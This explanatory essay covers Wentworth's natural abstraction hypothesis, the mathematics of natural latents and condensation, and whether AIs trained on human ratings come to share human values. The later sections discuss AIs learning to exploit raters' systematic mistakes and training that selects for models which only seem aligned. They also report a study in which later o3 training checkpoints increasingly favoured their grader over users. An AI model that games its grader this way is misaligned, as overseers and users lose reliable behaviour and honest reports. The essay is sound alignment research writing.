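# John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis and whether AIs learn human concepts

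## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in a series of online posts from late 2019 onwards. The hypothesis is that parts of the physical world can be summarized compactly, that a wide range of capable learners would come to use roughly the same summaries, and that most ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" or "person", are among them. It matters to alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, because of older worries that a small mistake in describing human values could be disastrous and that an advanced AI might not share the concepts people use to describe those values.

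### Fragile values and foreign concepts

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that held nearly everything people value, but lacked their dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. This thesis is now called value fragility, though it is a little narrower than the name suggests. Yudkowsky held that several different single omissions would each ruin the future, not that every omission would.

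Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind might not notice that something had gone wrong, because the standard for "wrong" in this case exists only in human brains. Human boredom is a product of evolution. Most goal-maximising systems would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Carlsmith states more generally that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Both versions of the thesis concern how bad an error would be. An AI's concepts bear on the separate question of how likely the error is.

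Human values take things like trees, cars and other people as inputs. People hardly care about the quantum states that make these things up. Even a complete list of human values would therefore use words like "person" and "forest", and an AI would have to find what those words refer to in its own model of the world. If the AI's ontology (the set of concepts in which it models the world) held nothing close to "person", the list would not work as intended.

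Yudkowsky expects roughly that. He has written that an AI's thoughts will not be "built up from the same concepts you use". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and adds that if he changed his own mind about it, the rest of his views would look much like Yudkowsky's. On Wentworth's account, then, much of their disagreement about AI risk comes from disagreeing about whether AIs will use human concepts. The hypothesis covers only concepts, so even if it is true, an AI could understand human boredom perfectly without ever being bored or caring whether anyone else was.

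### How the hypothesis took shape

Wentworth, who worked as an independent researcher, came to the subject through biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes a puzzle about the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists talk about it as though it gathers information and pursues sugar, yet their equations describe only chemistry. Expressing that talk mathematically requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which physics doesn't define. He went looking for a theory of abstraction because that boundary is an abstraction.

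In *What is Abstraction?* (December 2019), Wentworth began with the idea that an abstract model discards most of the information in a detailed one but can still answer some set of questions. A street map of New York omits potholes and building fronts but still shows the shortest route to Central Park. He saw at once that this definition was too broad, because anything can count as a map of anything else if you choose the questions to suit it. He then noticed that some large families of questions about a system all require roughly the same information to answer, and that the system determines which families these are. He called the summaries containing this information natural abstractions.

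By June 2020, in *Public Static*, Wentworth was picking the questions in a better way, by asking about things far away. Many noisy things lie between two distant things, and the noise wipes out fine detail. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor stop mattering within a few microns, apart from the numbers they encode.

Wentworth's April 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed a project to test the hypothesis, which it divided into three sub-claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions (independent numbers) than the system itself. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures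 learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth called the first two claims empirical. He called convergence more mathematical, something to prove theorems about, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems. His eventual aim was an instrument, which he compared to a thermometer, that would report the abstractions in the environment it was pointed at.

### A gas in a box

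The clearest case for the hypothesis is a gas, simplified to hard balls bouncing around a box without friction. In this example, an observer measures every ball very precisely and wants to predict where they will all be later.

If a ball rolls towards another a distance *L* away, and its direction is off by a tiny angle Δθ, in radians, it arrives off-centre by about *L*Δθ. If each ball has radius *R*, the struck ball then leaves in a direction that is off by about (*L*/2*R*)Δθ. After *n* collisions at the same spacing, the error is about (*L*/2*R*)<sup>*n*</sup>Δθ. With balls ten diameters apart, every collision multiplies the error by ten, so an initial error of a billionth of a radian grows to about one radian by the ninth collision, which is too large for a useful forecast. Measuring the initial direction to one more decimal place extends the forecast by only one collision.

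This is chaos in the mathematical sense. The collisions destroy no information, since the laws of motion are reversible. But a ball's position has infinitely many digits, the observer knows only the first few, and each collision makes later digits affect where the balls go next. The observer is left knowing how the measured digits relate to the unmeasured ones, which is about as useful as knowing that two hidden coins landed the same way up without knowing whether they are heads or tails.

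A few quantities remain predictable. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so an observer whose estimate of the total energy is one per cent off today will still be one per cent off after a trillion collisions. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay the same. Those three numbers are enough to predict the pressure using the ideal gas law. For everything else, the best available forecast spreads probability as evenly as the known energy allows (a Boltzmann distribution).

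This argument applies to any observer. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth points out that even a superintelligence has instruments of limited precision. As long as the billiard-ball picture fits the gas, a superintelligence would track the same conserved quantities as a human scientist and make the same long-range predictions. Measuring more finely could improve its short-range predictions, but it would not discover a fourth conserved quantity.

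Wentworth also gives a version of the argument without any physics. In it, a function takes a million input bits, and a coin toss sets the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole table of outputs and all but 50 of the input bits still has far less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the result. Nearly all functions of many inputs behave like this. An observer with incomplete information can use only the rare functions whose output is still predictable when a few inputs are unknown, and on this view shared concepts come from those functions.

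Chaos explains why a summary should be smaller than the system, but not why it should be much smaller. A balloonful of gas has about 10<sup>23</sup> particles, and a description that left out ten million of them would be smaller but useless. A summary of three numbers works because of what gases are like, so abstractability is an empirical claim. The best general evidence for it is probably the success of science. The 2021 post gives the example of a sled on a hill. Early scientists might have suspected that its speed depended on the phase of the moon, the latitude, a curse, or billions of other things, but controlling perhaps a dozen variables is enough to make the speed consistent.

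### From gears to trees

A gas is an unusually simple system, and few human concepts name conserved quantities. Wentworth next considers a solid object, in *Anatomy of a Gear*. Describing how the atoms in a gear are moving takes 3*n* numbers, where *n* is the number of atoms. Each atom's jiggling is somewhat related to that of its neighbours, but almost unrelated to that of atoms on the other side of the gear. Averaging over a small patch of metal cancels out the jiggling and leaves the speed at which the gear turns. That one number can be used to predict the motion of every other patch of the gear, and of the next gear along. Anyone predicting the gearbox can also replace all the atomic positions with a single rotation angle. Here "far away" means elsewhere in space, rather than later in time as it did for the gas.

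The same reasoning covers plates, pencils, rocks and most other hard objects in a house. On AXRP, Wentworth used the example of a water bottle. Six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid, even though the bottle contains roughly a mole of particles. Such summaries have limits, some of which he lists. Predicting the sound an object makes when struck requires information about its vibrations, which the summary leaves out. Cloth folds in too many ways for any short summary to describe its motion. Since a summary can answer a broad range of questions but not all of them, the hypothesis holds only if different minds ask many of the same questions.

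In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth argues that the word "tree" leaves out the positions of molecules and the pattern of the bark, and keeps the information that matters at a distance, including what one tree reveals about other trees. On his account, a concept is natural if it does this without depending much on the exact meaning of "far away". He argues that minds and neural networks would learn such concepts because they can't carry all the low-level information and have to compress it, and a summary of what matters at a distance is an efficient way to do so. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest, by contrast, could predict the forest without having any simple representation of a tree.

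This is plausible, but nobody has derived "tree" from the physics of wood the way one can calculate the relevant variables of a gas. For everyday concepts, Wentworth relies partly on how children learn words. A baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> labelled pictures. So the baby must already have a short list of candidate categories and only need to work out which one the word refers to. That seems right, but it is better evidence about people than about AIs, because babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, and the short list might come from that brain rather than from anything about apples.

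Philosophers have long debated a version of this question, asking whether categories such as "gold" are natural kinds, which follow divisions in nature, or products of human convention. Wentworth sides with nature, and he holds that cars and pencils can be natural abstractions as readily as trees, whereas philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

### Four claims that can come apart

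In March 2023, the researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divided the claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn the same concepts" into four claims. They treated these separately from Wentworth's mathematical account of what the summaries are, which could be mistaken even if learners do converge on the same concepts.

The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most learners draw on the same, fairly small set of abstractions. One learner may track a gear's speed and another its temperature or mass, but none tracks the path of a particular atom. The second claim is that the set is roughly discrete, meaning that its items are separate, with little in between. The third is that general-purpose learners, such as humans or a broadly capable AI, can acquire any abstraction in the set. For example, someone who grew up without snow has no concept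 of it, but can form one after seeing it only a few times. The fourth is that humans and machine-learning models are both among the learners that use this set, though this does not mean that humans already use all of it.

Any one of these could be false with the other three true. For example, concepts could be separate and teachable but so numerous that two learners working independently would rarely choose the same ones. Humans and machines could then learn each other's concepts with effort, but there would be no small common stock. Concepts could also fail to be discrete. Write ω for a gear's rotation speed and *T* for its temperature. A learner could track ω and *T* separately, or it could track only the product ω<sup>α</sup>*T*<sup>β</sup>, for any choice of the exponents α and β. If every learner settled on its own exponents, they would all be summarising the same two facts about the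 gear, but their concepts would vary continuously, with no natural boundaries between them.

The third claim would fail if an AI's concepts came from the common stock but included many that no human could grasp. People might then be able to describe what they want in terms the AI shares, but be unable to follow much of its thinking. The stock might also be real, discrete and available to every general learner, while the neural networks people build relied on something else, such as surface regularities in their training data. The hypothesis would then be true of most minds but wouldn't help people understand those networks.

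I think the claim that concepts are discrete matters most for value fragility. Wentworth claims only that learners converge on *approximately* the same concepts, and Yudkowsky worries about small errors. If concepts are discrete, an approximate match probably means that the AI has learned the same concept, with some fuzziness at its boundaries. If they form a continuum, an AI's nearest equivalent of "person" could differ slightly from the human one, and an optimiser could exploit the difference.

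"Most" is the weakest word in all four claims. When the interviewer on AXRP asked which agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address the question. He later gave a working answer, distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, which includes brains and neural networks but is still imprecise. Until someone makes it more precise, a defender can dismiss any learner with strange concepts as an exception, since the claims are only about most agents.

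## The mathematics of translating concepts between minds

To prove that different learners arrive at the same concepts, you first have to define when two concepts are the same. Wentworth currently treats a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but never observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. If Alice and Bob are two learners and Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, then the value of Bob's determines the value of Alice's. Wentworth reached this definition after two earlier ones, both of which worked poorly for finite systems.

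### Whispers along a chain

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth models the world on the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Let *M*<sub>0</sub> be the original message and *M*<sub>*n*</sub> the version that reaches the *n*th player. Their mutual information is the number of bits of information about *M*<sub>0</sub> in *M*<sub>*n*</sub>. It can't rise along the line, because each player hears only the previous whisper, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each whisper loses almost no information about *M*<sub>0</sub>.

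Suppose the message is two random bits, and every player copies one perfectly but gets the other wrong 10% of the time. After one whisper, 0.53 bits of information about the unreliable bit remain. After ten whispers, about 0.008 bits remain, while the other bit is still intact. Over a long enough line, information either survives completely or disappears.

Wentworth shows that perfectly conserved information must travel through what he calls a deterministic constraint, a function of the message whose value stays the same from one player to the next, so that *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*M*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *f*<sub>*n*+1</sub>(*M*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) with probability 1. For the gas in a box, the messages are snapshots of the molecules at successive times, and the constraints are conservation laws.

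The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third and throws the third away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ², but the average length converges because generation *n* has 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings and adds only σ²/2<sup>*n*</sup> to the variance of the average. Summed over all generations, the added variance is σ², the same as the variance of a single cut's error.

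The theorem is correct but proves rather little. A commenter on the post called the mathematics close to tautological. The function *f*<sub>*n*</sub> can always be the whole set of probabilities that *M*<sub>*n*</sub> implies for *M*<sub>0</sub>, and the theorem then shows little more than that information can't keep being lost indefinitely. It doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. The summary can also change if you follow a different chain of variables through the same system.

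### What survives resampling

In early 2022 Wentworth stopped relying on a particular chain and asked which information a system stores in many places. He tested this by discarding the value of one variable, drawing a new value using the probabilities implied by all the others, and repeating this many times with different variables. Any information about the starting state that survives this process must have been redundant.

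Suppose a note records how a tossed coin landed. If the note is always right, you can redraw each from the other forever without losing the result. If the note is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of changing the result, and ten redraws erase nearly all information about the original toss. A gear's speed survives redrawing any one patch of its metal, because you can still work out the speed from the other patches.

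This gives one summary for the whole system. Information that travels through many layers of a system has to be present in every layer, so it survives when you redraw any one of them. But if every combination of values has some chance of occurring, repeated redrawing eventually erases all the information in a finite system. Wentworth's example is a stick measured *n* times, with a typical error of σ. Each round of redrawing moves the average measurement by about σ/√*n*, so after *T* rounds it has drifted by about σ√(*T*/*n*). Information about the length survives only while *T* is much smaller than *n*. Wentworth dealt with this by assuming infinitely many variables, and openly left the details of the limits for a mathematician to work out.

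### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the endless process with two conditions that a finite system can meet. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent variable.

*Mediation* means that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent once you know Λ:

P[*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ] = P[*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ] · P[*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ]

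*Redundancy* means that either part alone determines Λ:

H(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = H(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0

Here the conditional entropy H(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once you know *X*<sub>1</sub>. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close, since you can estimate it from any sizeable chunk, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

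Each condition is easy to meet alone. *X*<sub>1</sub> itself always mediates, because once you know *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> adds no information about it. A constant is always redundant, because you can determine it from either part. To meet both conditions, a natural latent has to contain everything the two parts share and nothing found in only one of them.

The main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. Let Λ mediate and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. For any given value of Λ, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal can't vary. Each value of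 Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to the values of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and that each has a latent that mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. They may disagree about anything else. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

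The "if" half follows from the main theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, so Alice's guarantee requires hers to be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. He could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so hers must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> too. Together, these two conditions are the definition of redundancy. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same concept under different names.

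Real systems meet the conditions only approximately. The mediation error is the number of bits of information that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> still share once you know Λ, and the redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) and H(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>). With two observables, a mediating latent determines a redundant one to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually agree, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits of information about Carol's result.

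### Two pairs of bits

A small example shows when a natural latent exists. Let *S*, *A* and *B* be independent fair bits, with *X*<sub>1</sub> = (*S*, *A*) and *X*<sub>2</sub> = (*S*, *B*). Once you know *S*, only *A* is uncertain in *X*<sub>1</sub> and only *B* in *X*<sub>2</sub>. *A* and *B* are independent, so *S* mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. You can also read *S* from either pair, so it is redundant as well, which makes it an exact natural latent. If Alice uses *S*, she can be sure that Bob's latent contains it, even if he prefers (*S*, *A*) or all three bits. If she uses (*S*, *A*) and Bob uses *S*, he can't work out *A* from his latent.

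Now let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be single fair bits that agree 90% of the time. An exact natural latent would have to satisfy *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) in every case that can occur. All four combinations can occur, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(0) and *f*<sub>1</sub>(1) must each equal both *f*<sub>2</sub>(0) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(1). The latent would have to be a constant, but a constant can't explain why the bits usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists.

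Taking *X*<sub>1</sub> as the latent gives perfect mediation, but someone who sees only *X*<sub>2</sub> still has −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about *X*<sub>1</sub>, nearly half of its one bit.

More data can fix this. The two bits would agree 90% of the time if each were a copy of a hidden fair bit, with a 5.3% chance of being wrong. If each observable contained eleven such copies, a majority vote among them would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times, and the hidden bit would be very nearly a natural latent.

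| Observables | Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*S*, *A*) and (*S*, *B*) | *S* | 0 | 0 |
| (*S*, *A*) and (*S*, *B*) | (*S*, *A*) | 0 | 1 |
| Two bits that agree 90% of the time | a constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two bits that agree 90% of the time | *X*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0.47 |
| Two sets of eleven noisy reports | the hidden bit | 0 | under 0.0002 |

This is probably why the theory suits gears and gases, in which every chunk contains an enormous number of atoms.

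### What the critics said

Most of the published criticism dates from March 2023, before the work on natural latents. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who had also separated the hypothesis into its component claims, objected that the results didn't account for how minds encode information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled by such a function contains the same information as the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory, although nobody could use one in place of the other. Wentworth agreed entirely and said encoding had become his main line of work.

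The 2025 theorem still has this gap. It guarantees that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but possibly one that no computer could evaluate in the lifetime of the universe. This matters for alignment because people would need to find a concept inside an actual AI.

Another objection was that the definitions depend on how you divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. If you describe them by their positions, you can tell the side from either position, so that information is redundant. You could equally describe them by their centre of mass and their separation. Positions of 3 and 5 give the same separation as positions of −5 and −3, so you can't tell the side from the separation, and the information is no longer redundant.

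Wentworth replied that physics settles the matter, because things mostly interact with their neighbours. In his view, variables that mix distant patches of space make no sense, but changing the description *within* a patch does no harm. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, because physicists reasonably describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes distant things together. Many small changes of description in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that involves the whole system.

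Wentworth and Lorell handle this by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. That seems a modest assumption for two lumps of metal, especially since either agent can redescribe the inside of a lump without affecting the result. It is harder to say what the two parts would be for a concept like "fairness".

The critics also objected to the use of infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information reaches another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance would discard it. Wentworth accepted this objection and also withdrew his 2022 claim to have basically proved abstractability, the part of the hypothesis about small summaries. His theorems had never addressed the size of the summary, and he now doubted that deterministic constraints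 had to be few.

Wentworth had hoped to show that once you know the abstractions, the remaining low-level detail follows a maximum-entropy distribution, which is as spread out as the known facts allow. This would have made the detail much easier to calculate with. He mentioned a proof in his 2022 plan update, but it was wrong, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

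Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a harsher review later that month. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought he had oversold his results. The resampling theorem needed infinitely many variables, and Soares asked how it could apply to windows, of which there are only finitely many. He also criticised the theorem behind the maximum-entropy work, a generalisation of an older result in statistics, for assuming that a short summary of the data exists, when that was what needed explaining. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap, and later said he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

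The 2025 paper largely answers the complaint about infinity. It deals with finite systems, states its errors in bits and proves its results in full. It only partly explains why summaries exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables share a deterministic constraint and are otherwise independent, but they don't show how often physical systems meet that condition.

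The theorem also has two limits when applied to AI. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, which fails wherever an AI predicts better than people do. It also doesn't show that either of them *will* use a natural latent. The paper offers an informal argument that they will. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so it should suit a system with little capacity to pass information along. It is also the largest latent that is redundant, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't prove convergence, the claim that different learners end up with the same concepts.

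In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth lists gaps in his theory, some of which his critics have also pointed out. Natural latents specify what information has to pass between parts of a system, but not which ways of representing it are natural. They may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as the voltages and currents in a circuit, but not how those variables are related. They also don't provide a way to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. Wentworth would also like to know why so many kinds of technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether every natural description takes that form. He considers the theory of how trained networks represent any of this even less developed.

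### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation treats the same problem as one of filing information. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A good filing system keeps the total amount of text fetched low for every combination of questions.

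In the example with *S*, *A* and *B*, a clerk could keep *S* in one shared notebook and *A* and *B* in private ones. To answer a visitor who asks about both *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, the clerk then reads three bits, the theoretical minimum. Copying *S* into both private notebooks would raise that to four. Eisenstat calls a filing system perfect if every combination of questions can be answered by reading the minimum number of bits, and he proves that any two nearly perfect systems for the same material approximately correspond. A natural latent is the simplest case, with one shared notebook and one private notebook for each observable. Condensation can also handle many concepts at once, each relevant to different things.

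The theory has some of the same weaknesses. The two bits that agree 90% of the time have no perfect filing system. If *X*<sub>1</sub> goes in the shared notebook, answering a question about *X*<sub>2</sub> alone requires reading 1.47 bits instead of one. If each bit has its own notebook, answering a question about both requires reading two bits instead of 1.47. Demski points out that the theory also ignores how much computation is needed, so translating between two equivalent filing systems might still be impossible in practice.

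*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) used the filing cost to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. A sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are usually inactive, did best on the openings of children's stories. It did worse than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because it split that choice into separate yes-or-no features. The extraction method therefore affected which concepts were found. Kirchner did not test whether two sets of concepts with low filing costs agree, which is the subject of Eisenstat's theorem.

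*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes cases in which concepts may not match one to one. The strongest versions of the theorem require concepts to be well separated, but the shapes of a tree and one of its branches overlap, and seeing the branch tells you something about the tree. A clearer example is a random walk, in which a point steps left or right at each moment. One observer might summarise the walk by its position at certain times, and another at slightly different times. Both summaries are good, and a few numbers from one are enough to estimate any number in the other, but no single number in one corresponds to a single number in the other. If everyday concepts are like this, an AI could know everything people know about trees without having any one concept that matches "tree".

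## From shared concepts to shared values

Getting from shared concepts to an AI that shares human values takes three claims. The first is that the inputs to values, such as other people and forests, are natural abstractions. The second, which is stronger, is that human values themselves are natural abstractions too, so an AI studying people would form a compact concept of what they want. The third is that the AI will be motivated to pursue what that concept describes. Wentworth is confident about the inputs, undecided about values, and pessimistic about whether current training methods will produce the right goal.

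### The pointers problem

People care about the world, not just their impressions of it. Someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing it was. But "the tree" is a latent variable in that person's model of the world, and physics alone doesn't determine which atoms it refers to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

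He explains it with an idealised human who has a probabilistic model *M* of the world and chooses the action *a* that maximises

E<sub>*M*</sub>[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *X* stands for the variables in the model, most of which the person can't observe, and *u* measures how good a given state of those variables is. An AI assistant should try to increase *u*, not just the person's estimate of it. But *u* is defined only for the variables in *M*. If the AI adopts *M*, it also adopts the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may lack some of the inputs to *u*. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world has no ghosts in it.

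If an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, the person won't notice a genocide in an obscure country unless the pictures include it, probably as a photograph of a news report. The AI may then learn that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's proposed actions instead doesn't help much, because they can't foresee all the effects of those actions. Behaviour is also an incomplete guide to what people value, because they can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

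Natural abstractions would solve part of this problem. If a person and an AI both have a natural latent for the same tree, each latent determines the other, by the translation theorem. The wish for a healthy tree then refers to something in both models, although a wish about ghosts would still refer to nothing.

### Alignment by default

Earlier in 2020, in *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth had estimated a roughly 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would produce an aligned AI without any special effort.

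Wentworth starts with an AI trained only to predict. A simulation of a person would contain that person's values without representing them simply, just as a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains trees without representing them simply. Neural networks seem to be different, since some represent trees with a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons. Wentworth calls this a simple embedding. He thought that values might be part of the concept "human", as a branching pattern is part of the concept "tree", and gave a 70% chance that predictive training would produce a simple embedding of values.

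Developers then train the AI on some proxy for what people want, such as human ratings. The AI already has a concept of human values, so it could score well by using that concept to guess what the raters will like. Wentworth hoped it would then pursue the concept itself, and gave this a 10–20% chance if the simple embedding existed. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate.

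He halved that figure for the long run, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its more powerful successors and nobody could reliably check that it was aligned. But if it was, he thought the outcome would be close to the best possible, because an AI pursuing a basically correct concept of human values wouldn't pass on an error that grew with each generation.

Wentworth later said that he had failed to distinguish values from their inputs in the post. The 70% was his probability that both the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the inputs to values are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions. They vary between cultures much more than ideas of what counts as a tree.

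This correction weakens the original argument, because an AI could have a perfect concept of "person" without any compact concept of what people want. Wentworth answers that values only need to be simple to describe *given* the other concepts the AI has learned. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* restated this in terms of learning theory, saying that training an AI to predict the world from abundant unlabelled data could reduce the number of labelled examples it needs to learn human values, but not to zero.

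### Which values?

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, worries that there are too many natural abstractions. In *Take 4* (December 2022), he notes that people have many ways of talking about one another, and that several different concepts are called "human values". If one of them is natural, most of the others probably are too, and they may even form a continuum. Developers would then have to choose their examples carefully to pick out the right one.

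A reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. It claims that AIs would use the most natural ones, which are those that efficient learners favour and that have the simplest embeddings. A commenter objected that this seems to concede Steiner's point, since the most natural concept of human values may not be the one people would want an AI to optimise. The reply makes it easier to predict which concept an AI will use, but gives no reason to think that concept is the right one.

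Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks finding a concept of human values is the easy part. In a comment on *Alignment By Default*, he says that an AI trained on human language will learn what people mean by "human values" whether or not the hypothesis is true. You could say the words and see which neurons respond, though he doubts this would work well. The trouble is that people use the phrase in contradictory ways. He expects an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term would produce a lot of performative virtue and do little to improve the world.

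One could aim instead for the values that an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection, but Byrnes says he wouldn't recognise that concept even after seeing ten examples. He thinks most of the work lies in choosing the right concepts, pointing an AI at them, and detecting when they fail in unfamiliar situations. He considers Wentworth's 10% much too high. Wentworth replied that he doubts, for the same reasons, that values are natural abstractions, but he is still fairly confident that the inputs to those values are.

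### A narrow window

Even an AI with a perfect concept of human values may learn to use a concept of the rating process instead. Raters make systematic mistakes, and a learner that predicts those mistakes will score better than one that predicts only what is good for people. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to suggest human values but too noisy to reveal how the ratings were produced. He warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

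A toy calculation shows what its size depends on. Suppose raters judge answers good or bad, press the wrong button at random 10% of the time, and are systematically fooled in 1% of cases. Suppose also that a model of the raters, including what fools them, takes 100 more bits to describe than human values do. Each case that fools the raters then favours the longer model by an average of 0.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 2.5 bits. That is about 0.025 bits per rating, so the longer model's better fit outweighs its extra length after roughly 3,900 ratings.

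It takes only about 16 ratings to pick out human values from a million other concepts that each differ from them half the time. The window therefore runs from about 16 to 3,900 ratings. If the raters press the wrong button 40% of the time, it runs from about 340 to 85,000. More noise raises both ends of the window but keeps the upper end at about 250 times the lower. Increasing that ratio would require raters who are fooled less often or a rating process that is harder to describe.

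Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would distinguish the proxy from human values. Developers might still find a working objective by trying many and keeping the AIs that behaved well. But this would also select for AIs that merely seemed to behave well, which he thought was the most likely way for the plan to fail. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he still gives alignment by default about a 10% chance. He expects the part about natural abstractions to work and the part about rewarding networks to fail.

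### What happened during o3's training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence about the window. It examines four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones that score well. The run aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

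A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. A second version swapped the preferences. If the copies' coding style follows the grader's described preference in both versions, that is evidence that the model's goal is to please the grader. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership, and with a fictional EU law as a control.

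Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so later checkpoints weren't simply becoming more responsive to every authority.

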